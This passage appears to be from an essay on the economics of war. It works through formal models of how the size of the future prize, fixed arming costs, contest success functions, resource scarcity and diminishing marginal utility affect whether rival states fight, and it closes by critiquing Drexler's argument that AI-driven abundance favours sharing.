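The left side is what the group gives up this year by fighting. The right side is what it can expect to gain later.

Suppose each group produces 10 a year, an attacker has a 55% chance of winning because it strikes first, and a war destroys half of one year's output. The winner takes everything from then on. If each year counts for 80% as much as the year before, W is 100 and Q is 50. A group that attacks can expect 5.5 this year instead of 10, so it gives up 4.5. It can expect to gain 5 from next year on, which is worth 4 today. Neither group attacks, because 4 is less than the 4.5 it would give up.

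In a country that is permanently half as rich, a group that attacked would give up 2.25 for a later gain worth 2, so peace still holds. But if output falls from 10 to 8 for a single year, an attacker would give up only 3.6, while victory would still bring a gain worth 4. Both groups then have a reason to attack, even though they are much richer than people in the permanently poor country. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also consider groups with only partial information about the state of the economy. Each group worries that the other has seen signs of a slump and is about to attack, which makes war more likely.

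A future boom can have the same effect as a slump today. If each group still produces 10 this year but W and Q both double, the later gain from attacking rises from 4 to 8, while the sacrifice stays at 4.5. Blattman and Miguel nevertheless say the model predicts a lower risk of war when people expect their incomes to grow. Their condition supports this only if growth raises the value of peace enough relative to the value of victory. For example, peace might attract investors who would stay away from a country that had just fought a civil war. If Q doubled to 100 while W stayed at 100, neither group would gain by fighting.

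### The cost of staying armed

Peace can have fixed costs too, and growth then has the opposite effect. *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) models two groups that compete for a country's output. They can settle each year, but neither can promise to disarm, so both have to keep buying weapons. A war destroys part of one year's output but eliminates the loser, so the winner never has to arm again.

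Suppose each of two groups spends 5 a year on weapons, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before. The future cost of arming both groups is worth 90 today. If a war would destroy a fifth of one year's output, the groups can agree on peace only if that fifth is worth at least 90, so annual output must be at least 450. A country with lower output would have a war, but growth could make peace possible because the destruction rises with output while the cost of staying armed does not.

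McBride and Skaperdas suggest that spending on weapons might be fixed in many poor countries, where groups have trouble borrowing money or getting around an arms embargo. When they instead let each group choose how much to spend, spending rises in proportion to the prize, as in the Tullock contest, so income no longer affects the choice between war and peace.

Caring more about the future makes war more likely in both versions. If next year counted 95% as much as this year, instead of 90%, the future cost of arming would be worth 190 today, and peace would require an annual output of at least 950. A war that takes several battles to win is less tempting because the savings arrive later, but caring more about the future still makes it more likely.

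Conflict can become more wasteful when rivals care more about the future. In the model in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996), rivals waste more when they value the future more, when their resources can grow faster and when they have more resources to begin with. This is surprising because people who care about the future are usually thought more likely to cooperate. In a standard repeated game, a long "shadow of the future", game theorists' term for the weight of later consequences, helps cooperation because anyone who cheats today has years of retaliation to fear.

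As McBride and Skaperdas point out, that model does not distinguish fighting from settling under the threat of a fight. It is therefore better evidence about arms races than about decisions to go to war. In 2000, Garfinkel and Skaperdas modeled the decision to go to war. The two sides in their model know each other's strength and still fight because victory brings lasting advantages.

Blattman and Miguel explain how both views of patience can be right. Patience discourages war if the victim will be able to retaliate. It encourages war if winning today improves a side's position for years, or if peace would require years of defensive arming. The most important factor is how much power the loser keeps. A patient government has reason to fear more fighting after a border skirmish, because both armies survive, but not after a war that eliminates the rival.

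The same result holds for a declining state in the two-date model. Suppose the later value is 3, and A's odds again fall from 70% to 30%. A attacks if it gives the later period more than half as much weight as the present, and prefers peace if it gives it less than half. A far-sighted government would therefore start a war here that a short-sighted one would avoid.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, add trade to this kind of model. Two countries dispute a resource such as land or oil, decide how much of it to spend on weapons, and then either fight or settle and trade. In their model, peace is more likely to last when war is very destructive and when the countries discount the future heavily. McBride and Skaperdas had already found support for the prediction about patience in a 2014 laboratory experiment.

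Trade can offset the attraction of a decisive victory. War would end trade in later years as well as this one, so the cost of losing it grows as the future becomes more valuable. If the countries produce sufficiently different goods, their gains from trade can keep the peace even when war destroys nothing. If their goods are more alike and war is only moderately destructive, peace may last only between countries of unequal size. Countries of equal size gain more from trading with each other, but they also spend more on arming against each other, so each would save more by eliminating its rival.

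### When peace itself holds back growth

In all these models the declining side, or either of two equals, starts the war. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) explains why a weak state might attack even while catching up. A powerful state can use tariffs or control of raw materials to take part of what a weaker challenger produces. The challenger cannot threaten war effectively enough to keep the full return on its investments, so it invests too little. If it fought and won, it could keep everything it produced and would invest more.

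Monteiro and Debs's model allows payments larger than the current year's output, so the limit in Slantchev's example does not apply. If the amount to divide were fixed, the two states could always find a peaceful bargain. War happens when the output wasted under peace is worth more than the combined cost of fighting, which the model treats as a fixed amount in each period.

Their formula implies that higher productivity can bring war closer. Suppose output equals ten times the square root of what the challenger invests. If the challenger kept all its output, it would invest 25 and produce 50, for a net gain of 25. If it expects to keep only 60%, it invests 9 and produces 30, for a total net gain of 21 to be shared with the hegemon, so peace wastes 4. If productivity doubles, the best possible net gain rises to 100, the gain under peace to 84, and the waste to 16. If a war would cost the two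 states 10 in total, they can avoid it only at the lower productivity.

In both worlds the waste is 16% of the best possible gain. If the cost of war also grew in proportion to that gain, productivity would not affect the choice, and both worlds would make the same one. Fixed costs are a convenient assumption, but war may cost more when economies are richer, because they can build more bombers and have more factories for an enemy to bomb.

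More of the possible gain is lost when the challenger is weaker. A challenger that expected to keep only 30% of its output would invest so little that 49% of the possible gain would be lost. It would have a poor chance of winning a war, but its prospects under peace would also be poor.

Monteiro and Debs see this mechanism in Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Japan's economy had grown from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940. On the usual theory, Japan should have waited because it was rising. But it depended on American oil, and the United States cut off the supply in July 1941 after Japan moved into Southeast Asia to secure its own resources. Japanese leaders concluded that the two countries' policies were incompatible and chose war against a much stronger opponent. Monteiro and Debs present this mechanism as one of several causes. Fear of economic strangulation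 clearly influenced the decision, which fits their theory, but the case cannot show whether a richer future would have made Japan more willing to attack.

### A chance of losing everything

The worst thing a war could do is destroy the entire future, including ports that nobody has built yet. A large enough war might do this, and the loss would be greater if the future were richer. The fixed-cost argument may seem to ignore this risk.

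Suppose a war has a chance x of leaving nothing for anyone. With no other costs, the attacker does better by fighting if

(1 − x)aV > sV.

V appears on both sides and cancels. For a state that values wealth linearly, a 20% chance of losing everything is as bad as a certain loss of 20%. Powell's formula for the value of fighting, p(1 − d), therefore also works for a war that risks everything if we replace d with x, the chance of total loss. In the example where fighting offers 58% and peace 45%, the attacker should fight if x is below about 22%, whether V is 100 or 100,000.

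The risk to the future makes war less attractive. If the same attacker also faces a fixed cost of 26, a 5% chance of losing everything raises its threshold from 200 to about 257, and a 25% chance rules out war. But as long as the chance stays the same, growth never deters a state that would otherwise attack, because the gain from winning grows along with the possible loss.

How much risk a state would accept depends on how far its odds of winning will fall. For the state whose odds fall from 70% to 30%, attacking is worth 0.7(1 − x) of V2 when V2 is so large that today's wealth and the fixed costs hardly matter. If the state waits, its rival could expect 0.7(1 − x) of V2 from a later war, which carries the same risk, so the rival would concede only the rest, 1 − 0.7(1 − x). Attacking is better if x is below about 29%, so the state would accept a one-in-four chance of destroying everything,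 however much larger V2 became.

Peace may also be risky. If waiting leaves a chance y that some other disaster destroys everything, the attacker compares (1 − x)a with (1 − y)s. With a 25% risk from war and a safe peace, it would compare 43.5% with 45% and wait. If peace carried a 10% risk, it would compare 43.5% with 40.5% and attack. The total value of the future still cancels, so only the difference between the two options matters.

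Growth could favour peace by raising x. A richer world might have deadlier weapons, which could raise the chance of total loss in a war from 5% to 30%. In the example, the attacker would then decide not to fight. But the deterrent would be the weapons, which would work equally well in a world that had not grown richer.

### A tiny risk to an immense future

The size of the future can also seem to justify an attack by someone with no interest in conquest. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström imagines that the CIA tells the American president about a madman in Germany who is trying to build a doomsday weapon. He has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and no one knows who or where he is. A president who counted every possible future life might decide to destroy all of Germany with nuclear weapons. Häggström uses the case to warn against taking such calculations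 literally as a guide to policy.

The president's reasoning follows the fixed-cost formula. The attack would kill about 80 million people, however many might live in the future. If it were certain to stop the madman and did no other harm, it would improve the future's chance of survival by one in a million. The attack would then save more lives on average than it took if the president expected more than 80 trillion future lives (80 million divided by one millionth). A large enough future can apparently justify any fixed amount of killing for any reduction in risk.

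But destroying Germany would also endanger the future. Other nuclear powers might retaliate, or arm themselves against a country capable of such an act. If the attack added a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, it would do ten times as much harm to the future as the madman does. The advantage of attacking, a − s in the formula, would then be negative, so a larger future would only strengthen the case against the attack.

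The president could also order a police search. If that removed half the danger and did little harm, the attack would remove only the other half, and the threshold would rise from 80 trillion future lives to 160 trillion. This reply is weaker, because a large enough future would still favor the attack unless the search reduced the danger as much as the attack would. A moral rule against killing millions of innocent people does not have this weakness, because under such a rule no benefit, however large, can outweigh the deaths.

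Even a president who rejected that rule would need to know whether the attack made extinction more or less likely. Nobody can estimate the effects of a nuclear war to within one part in a million. When the future is immense, the 80 million deaths hardly affect the total, so the case for attacking depends almost entirely on whether the attack raises or lowers the risk of extinction, and that change is too small to measure.

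## When the odds or the winner's share depend on size

Even if war always destroys the same fraction of the total, a richer future can still affect the decision. The winner may be able to keep a different fraction of a larger total, or the odds of winning may change as both sides' forces grow.

### A prize that goes almost entirely to one side

Take a declining state that has only a 30% chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy half of everything. If the state waits, its rival will become dominant and take the same share, g, that a victor would take of whatever survived a war. The declining state's peace share is then 1 − g, so it does better by attacking if

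(1 − d)[pg + (1 − p)(1 − g)] > 1 − g.

| Share that goes to the dominant side (g) | Value of attacking, as a fraction of V | Value of waiting, as a fraction of V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The declining state should wait when the dominant side's share, g, is 70%. At 95%, it should attack, even though it will probably lose and half of the total will disappear. The choice switches when g passes about 81%.

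War also becomes less attractive as g rises, because the state will probably lose. But the value of waiting falls faster, because a state that waits is certain to be the loser. A state that expects almost nothing from peace has little to lose by fighting, even if its chance of winning is poor. If g were exactly 1, any war that the state might win would be better than waiting, as long as something survived. Even a state with a one-in-ten chance of winning a war that destroys nine tenths of everything should attack once g passes about 99%.

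The total matters if g rises with V. Economists might call this a convex prize, meaning one that grows faster than the total. If V rises from 100 to 1,000 and g rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the dominant side's peacetime holdings grow from 70 to 950, while the other side's grow only from 30 to 50. Waiting would give the declining state more than it would in the poorer world, but attacking would be worth 160 to it. Because g cannot exceed 1, further growth hardly affects the choice once nearly everything goes to one side.

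This result assumes that the rival can take as much by overtaking the declining state peacefully as by defeating it. If allies or laws kept the declining state's peace share at 30% while g rose to 95%, it would expect 16% from war and 30% from peace, so it would wait. The convex prize would then give a probable loser more reason for caution, but it would still encourage a probable winner. For a state with a 70% chance of winning, the same rise in g would increase the value of war from 29% to 34% of V, enough to make it attack if its peace share stayed at 30%.

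The rival has a strong reason to prevent the war. When g is 95%, it expects 95% of V from peace but only 34% from war, so it would gladly promise the declining state 20%. Because of the commitment problem, the declining state can't rely on that promise.

### Why the winner's share might grow

One possible reason the winner's share could grow with total wealth is that only a rich winner can afford the means to take more. Suppose a fleet strong enough to close the loser's ports permanently costs 200. A winner with 70% of a total of 100 cannot afford it, but a winner with 70% of 10,000 can buy it with less than 3% of its wealth and then use it to take most of what the loser still has.

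Increasing returns can also make the winner's share depend on the total, but they don't always. If two states hold 60% and 40% of the resources and output grows with the square of resources, the larger state produces 69% of the output whether the total is 100 or 10,000. Its share rises with the total only if the advantage of size becomes stronger as the states grow. For example, if a state with resources r produces r + r²/1,000, the larger state produces about 60% of the output when resources total 100 and 68% when they total 10,000.

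Fixed overheads have the opposite effect. If each state needs 20 units of resources to run its government, two states with 60 and 40 units have 40 and 20 left over, so the larger state has 67% of the combined surplus. If they have 600 and 400 units, the larger state has only 60%. A large economy's advantage over a small one therefore need not grow as both get richer.

A lead can also compound over time. If two economies start out equal and one grows continuously at a rate two percentage points higher than the other, the leader's share of their combined size after t years is

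1/(1 + e^(−0.02t)).

The leader's share is 73% after 50 years, 88% after 100 years and 98% after 200 years. These shares would be the same whether the economies grew at 1% and 3% or at 11% and 13%. If both grew at 13%, they would become enormously rich and remain equal in size. The shares depend on how large the gap in growth rates is and how long it lasts. A gap of one percentage point takes twice as long to produce the same shares, and if the follower matches the leader's growth rate from year 50 on, the leader's share stays at 73%.

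The formula assumes a lasting gap. It isn't evidence that any particular technology would create one, and followers can often copy what leaders invent.

If such a gap did last, caring about more distant years would increase both the total at stake and the leader's share of it. With growth rates of 1% and 3%, the leader would produce 64% of the two economies' combined output over 50 years. Over 200 years, it would produce 95%, and the combined output would be about 78 times as large. The prize would therefore be more convex for a government that looks 200 years ahead than for one that looks 50 years ahead.

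Winning a war may create a lasting lead. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, distinguish military power, which determines a side's odds in war, from political power, which determines its share in peace. In their two-period model, even a war that does not settle everything shifts both kinds of power towards the winner.

Suppose one side has 60% of the military power and 40% of the political power, and an indecisive war would move ten percentage points of each to the winner. Because this side would win 60% of the time, fighting would raise its expected share by two points in the first period. The new balance carries over, so its expected share would also be two points higher in the second period. If both periods were equally rich, it would therefore accept a war that cost up to 4% of one period's wealth, compared with 2% if it cared only about the present. If the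 second period were ten times as rich, it would accept a cost of up to 22% of the first period's wealth.

### How larger forces affect the odds

The total can also affect the decision by changing p, the attacker's odds of winning. In Jackson and Morelli's three cases, only relative wealth can affect the odds, but absolute size could matter too.

A contest success function is a rule that turns the forces on each side into odds of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two kinds. In the ratio form, which includes the Tullock contest, a side with force x that faces a rival with force y wins with probability

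x^m/(x^m + y^m).

The number m measures how decisive an advantage in force is. In the difference form, the probability is

1/(1 + e^(−k(x − y))),

where k has a similar role. The table uses m = 1 and k = 0.5.

| Forces | Odds of the larger side, ratio form | Odds of the larger side, difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 0.545 | 0.62 |
| 12 and 10 | 0.545 | 0.73 |
| 60 and 50 | 0.545 | 0.99 |
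| 60 and 59 | 0.504 | 0.62 |

Making both armies ten times larger does not change the odds in the ratio form, but in the difference form it turns a modest advantage into near certainty, because the gap between the armies grows from 1 to 10. If both armies grow but the gap stays at 1, the difference form gives the same odds as before, while the ratio form gives odds closer to even.

This can determine whether a declining state attacks. Suppose it has forces of 6 against 5 today but expects to have 5 against 6 later. Its odds will fall by 9 percentage points in the ratio form and by about 24 in the difference form. In Powell's repeated model, if war destroys 20%, a state attacks only when the shift is greater than 25 percentage points, so this one attacks in neither case. If all the forces double, the shift is still 9 points in the ratio form but rises to 46 in the difference form, where the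 state now attacks.

Growth in V has this effect only if the states spend some of their new wealth on their armies. Such growth also discourages whichever side is weaker now from attacking. In the difference form, a state with an army of size 5 facing one of size 6 has a 38% chance of winning, but if the armies grow to 50 and 60, its chance is below 1%.

### Which form is more realistic

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, explain that the ratio form can result when luck multiplies each side's strength, and the difference form when luck adds to it or subtracts from it. A general who wastes a third of any army is an example of multiplicative luck, and a storm that sinks ten ships, however large the fleet, is an example of additive luck. As fleets grow, losing ten ships matters less, so the larger fleet wins more reliably. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer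 contest*, consider additive luck as plausible as multiplicative luck in some applications.

Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit a war on an open battlefield, where both sides are well informed and weapons remain effective. He expects the difference form to fit better where the losing side has places to hide, information is poor, or the victor gets tired or distracted. In the ratio form, a side with no army loses everything to a rival with even one soldier. In the difference form with k = 0.5, an unarmed side would still have about a 5% chance of winning against a force of 6.

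He also argues that a side gains most in war by going from slightly weaker than its enemy to slightly stronger. The difference form has this property, but in the ratio form the gains from extra force start to shrink before the two sides are equal. When m is 3, for example, they start to shrink once a side has 79% of its rival's force.

*Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang 2009) compares the difference and ratio forms using two fighters against one. The difference form gives the pair the same odds as 1,001 fighters against 1,000, which seems too high for the army of 1,001. The ratio form gives the pair the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000.

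Hwang tested both forms on 315 seventeenth-century European battles. The ratio form fitted the results better, correctly predicting 67.6% of them, compared with 65.4% for the difference form. He also estimated a more general function with a parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and approaches 1 for the ratio form. His estimate was 1.13 (standard error 0.22). Hwang calls his conclusion tentative, and the data cover battles that usually lasted a day or two, not whole wars. Still, the results give some reason to assume that doubling both armies leaves the odds about the same, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

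The odds can change for reasons other than size. In Hwang's estimates, m is about 0.7 for the seventeenth-century battles and 3.4 for battles in the Second World War. A side with 20% more force would have a 53% chance of winning with the first value and a 65% chance with the second. The comparison is rough because force is measured in soldiers for the first set of battles and in combat power for the second. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, also regards decisiveness as crucial in determining who wins.

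In the extreme case, the stronger side always wins. The engineer Frederick Lanchester described such a battle during the First World War. If every soldier can fire at any enemy, each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the other's size, and its fighting strength depends on the square of its numbers. An army of 6 then defeats an equally skilled army of 5 with about 3.3 soldiers left. An army of 60 defeats one of 50 with about 33 left, so the result is again proportionally the same at every scale.

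That changes if the members of one side cannot fight together. Hwang calculates that an organised group that faces its opponents one at a time needs only the square root of their number to defeat them all. It needs more than 10 fighters against 100 scattered opponents, but only a little more than 100 against 10,000. If both sides grew a hundredfold, the organised side could therefore go from losing to winning easily.

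The size of the armies can also matter when a war can end in stalemate. Jia and Skaperdas describe a contest in which stalemate is treated as a win for nature, a third army that never grows. If nature's force is 11 and the two sides have forces of 6 and 5, the chance of a stalemate is 50%. If both sides' armies became ten times larger, that chance would fall to 9%, and the larger side's chance of winning would rise from 27% to 50%. A weak state that relies on mountains or distance to prevent decisive defeat could therefore lose that protection as both armies grew.

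Not every rule based on the difference between forces depends on scale. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes a family of difference-form functions that can give the same odds when all the forces grow in proportion.

### When a larger prize ends disarmament

In the Tullock contest, both sides arm however small the prize is. Hirshleifer shows that under the difference form, both can stay unarmed if the prize V is small enough. When neither side is armed, the first dollar one of them spends on weapons raises its expected prize by kV/4 dollars, so arming is worthwhile only if V is greater than 4/k.

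When k is 0.04, the limit is 100. With a prize of 100, two unarmed sides can each expect 50, and neither gains by buying weapons. With a prize of 400, each can expect 200 if both stay unarmed, but a side that spends about 66 on weapons while its rival spends nothing can expect 307 after subtracting that spending. Disarmament is no longer stable, even though both sides would be richer with the larger prize if they stayed unarmed.

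This effect depends on how much each side values the prize. In Hirshleifer's example, one side values it at 400 and the other at 100. The first side spends 66, and the second does best by spending nothing and accepting a 7% chance of winning. A larger prize can therefore lead to submission instead of an arms race if one side values it much more than the other does.

### When abundance makes a resource cheaper

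A prize's value can also grow more slowly than the amount of resources in it. Ten times as much oil may sell for less than ten times as much, because the price falls when there is more to sell. Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues show in *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (2011) how this affects a country that must choose between buying a resource and seizing it.

The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If it is below 1, buyers find the resource hard to do without, so when the supply falls by half, the price more than doubles and total spending rises. If it is above 1, the price less than doubles and total spending falls.

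In the simplest version of the model, an army of a certain size captures the whole stock, and a smaller army captures nothing. The buyer's gain from war is what it would otherwise have paid for the resource, minus the cost of the army. If the stock is e and the elasticity is σ, the total bill is proportional to

e^(1 − 1/σ).

Suppose a stock of 100 would cost the buyer 50 over the years, and the army costs 80.

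| Stock | Buyer's total bill if the elasticity is 0.5 | Buyer's total bill if the elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 400 | 12.5 | 100 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the buyer gains by attacking if the resource is scarce (a stock below 62.5), while with an elasticity of 2, the buyer gains if it is abundant (a stock above 256). The prize in the second case is still concave, meaning that it grows more slowly than the stock. Quadrupling the stock only doubles the prize's value.

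Abundance encourages war in the second case only because the cost of the army is fixed. If the cost grew in proportion to the stock, abundance would discourage war in both cases. At a cost of 0.8 for each unit of the stock, for example, the buyer would gain by attacking only when the stock was below about 79 with an elasticity of 0.5, or below about 39 with an elasticity of 2.

### Why a large stock may not keep the peace

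Acemoglu and colleagues focus on elasticities below 1 because the estimates they cite for oil are between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run and higher, but still below 1, in the long run. Oil runs out, and buyers and sellers know that it will, so these low elasticities don't necessarily mean that countries with plentiful oil are safe from attack.

If companies in the country that owns the oil expect an invasion in ten years, they will sell everything before then, because they would lose whatever was left. The buyer foresees this and prefers to invade while there is still oil to capture. The companies then sell even faster, which brings the expected war closer. If nothing limits how fast they can pump, any war happens at the start. With an elasticity below 1, it happens however large the stock is, provided the buyer can capture a large enough fraction of it. A limit on pumping speed can delay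 the war but does not prevent it if the buyer can capture nearly everything.

If the owner's government fears a disastrous war, it might keep the peace by slowing extraction and offering the buyer better terms. No single company has a reason to do this. But the government cannot promise good terms in future, so the buyer has to stay armed to get them, and the owner indirectly pays for those weapons. If the weapons become expensive enough, the owner may prefer a war that would not have happened in an ordinary market.

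Competition between buyers adds to the cost. In one version of the model, each buyer spends half the value of its share of the stock on weapons when there are two buyers, and four fifths when there are five.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the War of the Pacific, in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over guano and nitrate deposits from 1879 to 1884. British farmers, among the main buyers, were reluctant to switch to other fertilisers when prices rose. Chile won, and its national revenue rose from 15 million pesos in 1880 to 60 million in 1890. The case shows that a valuable resource can be worth a war, but the deposits had become valuable because people found new uses for them, not because they were running out.

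Ancient Lebanon's cedars are a closer match. The trees became scarce, and Egypt had no good substitute for their wood in building ships and temples. When Assyria banned timber exports to Egypt in the eighth century BC, the Egyptians supported rebellions against it. Acemoglu and colleagues use both cases as illustrations, but two cases cannot show how often scarcity leads to war.

The model's result also depends on the assumptions that the resource does not renew itself, that buyers cannot store it, and that the fraction an army captures does not depend on how much of it there is. Buyers must also value other goods linearly, so that spending more on the resource does not make each remaining dollar more valuable to them. A cheap substitute could raise the elasticity and limit how valuable the last of the resource becomes, as solar power might do for oil.

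Demand must also stay fixed as the stock changes. If a richer world has four times as much oil but also four times as many people who want it, the price stays the same and the prize is worth four times as much. The case for war then changes only if the costs, the odds or the shares change too.

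## Diminishing marginal utility and the fallback after failure

The calculations so far treat each extra dollar as worth the same to a state, however rich it already is. For people, each extra dollar usually adds less to well-being than the one before, so a $10,000 raise means more to a nurse than to a billionaire. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. If it also holds for states, a government that can expect a decent share of an enormous total may have little reason to risk that share in a war for more.

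### A thousand times as much to share

Drexler's (2018) talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* starts with two parties that each hold half of one unit of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but they still have a lot to fight over. A party that takes 90% of the new total leaves the other with 0.15, down from 0.5.

After a thousandfold expansion, by contrast, even a party left with 10% would have 100, or 200 times its original holding. Drexler thinks that AI could bring growth on this scale by automating production, and that leaders will be able to foresee it. His 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, puts the usual growth of the world economy at about 3.5% a year. At that rate, a thousandfold expansion would take about 200 years, far longer than any government plans ahead.

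Drexler then compares the outcomes by their utility instead of their size, using the logarithm for illustration. With logarithmic utility, every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

| | Total grows from 1 to 1.5 | Total grows from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gained by sharing equally | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Further utility from having 90% instead of 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |

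Having 90% of the total instead of 50% adds 0.59 to a party's utility, whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold. That is more than the party gains by sharing in the first case, but less than a tenth of the gain from sharing in the second.

The last step in Drexler's argument is that an attempt to take nearly everything may fail, because other parties will resist it. He concludes that the expected gain from such an attempt is negative, and that each party does best by aiming for a division the others find reasonably fair. The 2024 article adds that a conflict could end in global destruction.

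This conclusion depends on how much a party loses if it fails. A gain of 0.59 is small compared with 6.91, but a party that fails does not necessarily lose all 6.91.

### Why curvature alone changes nothing

The logarithm belongs to a family of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, under which attitudes to percentage gains and losses do not depend on wealth. For wealth x, they have the form

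u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

or u(x) = ln x when γ is 1. The number γ (gamma) is the degree of relative risk aversion. When γ is 0, utility is linear. When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose wealth has doubled, and when γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. An even chance of having $100 or $400 is as good as a certain $250 when γ is 0, $200 when it is 1 and $160 when it is 2.

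A γ of 2, which is common in macroeconomics, can imply extreme caution. *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008) gives an example in which someone with this γ prefers two cents for certain to an even chance of one cent or a million dollars.

Suppose that every possible outcome becomes N times as large. If γ is not 1, then

u(Nx) = N^(1 − γ) u(x),

so every utility is multiplied by the same positive number. If γ is 1, then

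u(Nx) = ln N + ln x,

so every utility rises by the same amount. Neither change affects which option has the highest average utility. The total therefore cancels for the whole family, just as it does when utility is linear.

Curvature changes the decision. In the earlier example, a side with a 60% chance of ending up with 63% of the total, and otherwise 7%, attacked if it expected 35% from peace, because with linear utility attacking was worth 40.6%. With logarithmic utility, attacking is worth only as much as a certain 26.2%, and with a γ of 2, a certain 15%. Both are less than 35%, so the side now prefers to wait, whether the total is 100 or 100,000.

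As Wakker explains, no other utility functions have this property. Skiadas (2016) gives a self-contained proof under general conditions in *Scale or Translation Invariant Additive Preferences*. A richer future can therefore change a risk-averse state's decision only if the state's risk aversion changes as it gets richer or if some outcomes do not grow with the total.

### What a failed grab leaves behind

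Suppose two sides each have half of a total of 1, which is about to grow to N. If they share it, each will have 0.5N. One side considers trying to grab 90%, which would give it 0.9N if it succeeds. If it fails, it will be left with a smaller amount F, its fallback. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than

[u(0.5N) − u(F)] / [u(0.9N) − u(F)].

If failure leaves the side with 5% of the new total, F is 0.05N. The side then needs a 53% chance of success with linear utility, 80% with logarithmic utility and 95% with a γ of 2. These thresholds are the same at every N. A thousandfold expansion makes sharing much better than the present, but it improves the outcome of a failed grab in the same proportion.

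Now suppose that failure returns the side to the 0.5 it has today, however large the total becomes.

| Total after growth (N) | Chance of success needed, linear utility | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 29% | 41% | 53% |
| 10 | 53% | 80% | 95% |
| 100 | 55% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 92% | 99.96% |

Because the fallback is fixed, the size of the future matters even with linear utility. The fallback shrinks from a third of the total when N is 1.5 to 0.05% when N is 1,000. But with linear utility the threshold hardly rises once N passes 10, because the side already stands to lose nearly all of its share. The effect is stronger with logarithmic utility, because each further tenfold expansion adds 2.3 to the loss from failure while the extra gain from success stays at 0.59.

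Lewandowski (2013) states that when a decision does not depend on scale, someone who accepts a gamble will also accept a larger one if its outcomes and their existing wealth grow by the same factor. The fixed fallback breaks this condition because the gains from sharing and grabbing grow, but the holdings that the side falls back on do not.

With a fixed fallback, the share a rival has to offer to prevent an attack also falls as N grows. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of success and failure would leave the attacker with 0.5. With logarithmic utility, the rival has to offer about 60% of the total when N is 1.5, but only 4.5% when N is 1,000. With linear utility, the share falls only from 67% to 54%. If failure instead leaves the attacker with 5% of the new total, the share with logarithmic utility is 28% whatever the value of N.

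The strength of the effect depends on how little extra wealth would add. New goods can give rich people more worth buying. For example, nobody could buy a smartphone in 1950 at any price. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* judges that new goods have slowed the decline in the value of extra consumption but not reversed it. Another, in the discussion of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, points out that wealth can keep mattering to someone who has even one kind of preference with logarithmic returns. Both comments are consistent with diminishing marginal utility, but neither supports the idea that a rich person has no use for more wealth.

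### Drexler's footnote

A footnote in the 2024 article discusses a weakness of logarithmic utility. Drexler grants that it makes the difference between $100,000 and $200,000 a year equal to the difference between $100 million and $200 million, whatever the person has now. But he thinks most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which someone views it, and the main argument likewise judges the larger share "as seen from the initial position".

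The starting position does matter if a side falls back to it after failing. A side that tries for 90% then risks the whole gain from sharing, so comparing 0.59 with 6.91 gives the right answer. This argument requires only ordinary expected utility.

If failure would leave the side with something other than its current holdings, measuring outcomes from those holdings makes no difference. Suppose the total, N, is 1,000 and failure leaves the side 5% of it. Sharing then adds 6.91 to the side's utility, a successful grab adds 7.50 and a failed one adds 4.61. Compared with sharing, the side would risk losing 2.30 to gain 0.59, so it needs an 80% chance of success, the same as when the total was 1.

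Drexler may instead be making a psychological claim, that people do not judge outcomes by a fixed utility function. Wakker offers some support for this, noting that in experiments people often seem to judge money as a gain or loss from what they have, and that a power function with a γ of about 0.7 fits some of these choices well. But applying that function to gains from today's holdings does not produce the effect Drexler needs. If failure leaves 5% of the new total, the necessary chance of success falls from 83% when N is 10 to 72% when N is 1,000, and then stays about there. Once the outcomes are huge, subtracting today's 0.5 from each hardly changes them, so the total cancels again.

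Research on perception does not clearly support the footnote either. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference that people notice is a constant fraction of what they are judging. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 could just tell 1,000 grams from about 1,020. *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory* (Sinn 1985) uses this law to derive constant relative risk aversion, the family of utility functions for which size cancels out.

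Even if leaders did care less about doubling a windfall, their restraint might not last. A government that now has 0.5 might see little difference between 500 and 900. But once it is used to having 500, 900 may look as attractive as a similar increase would today. The agreement to share would then have to survive this change in attitude.

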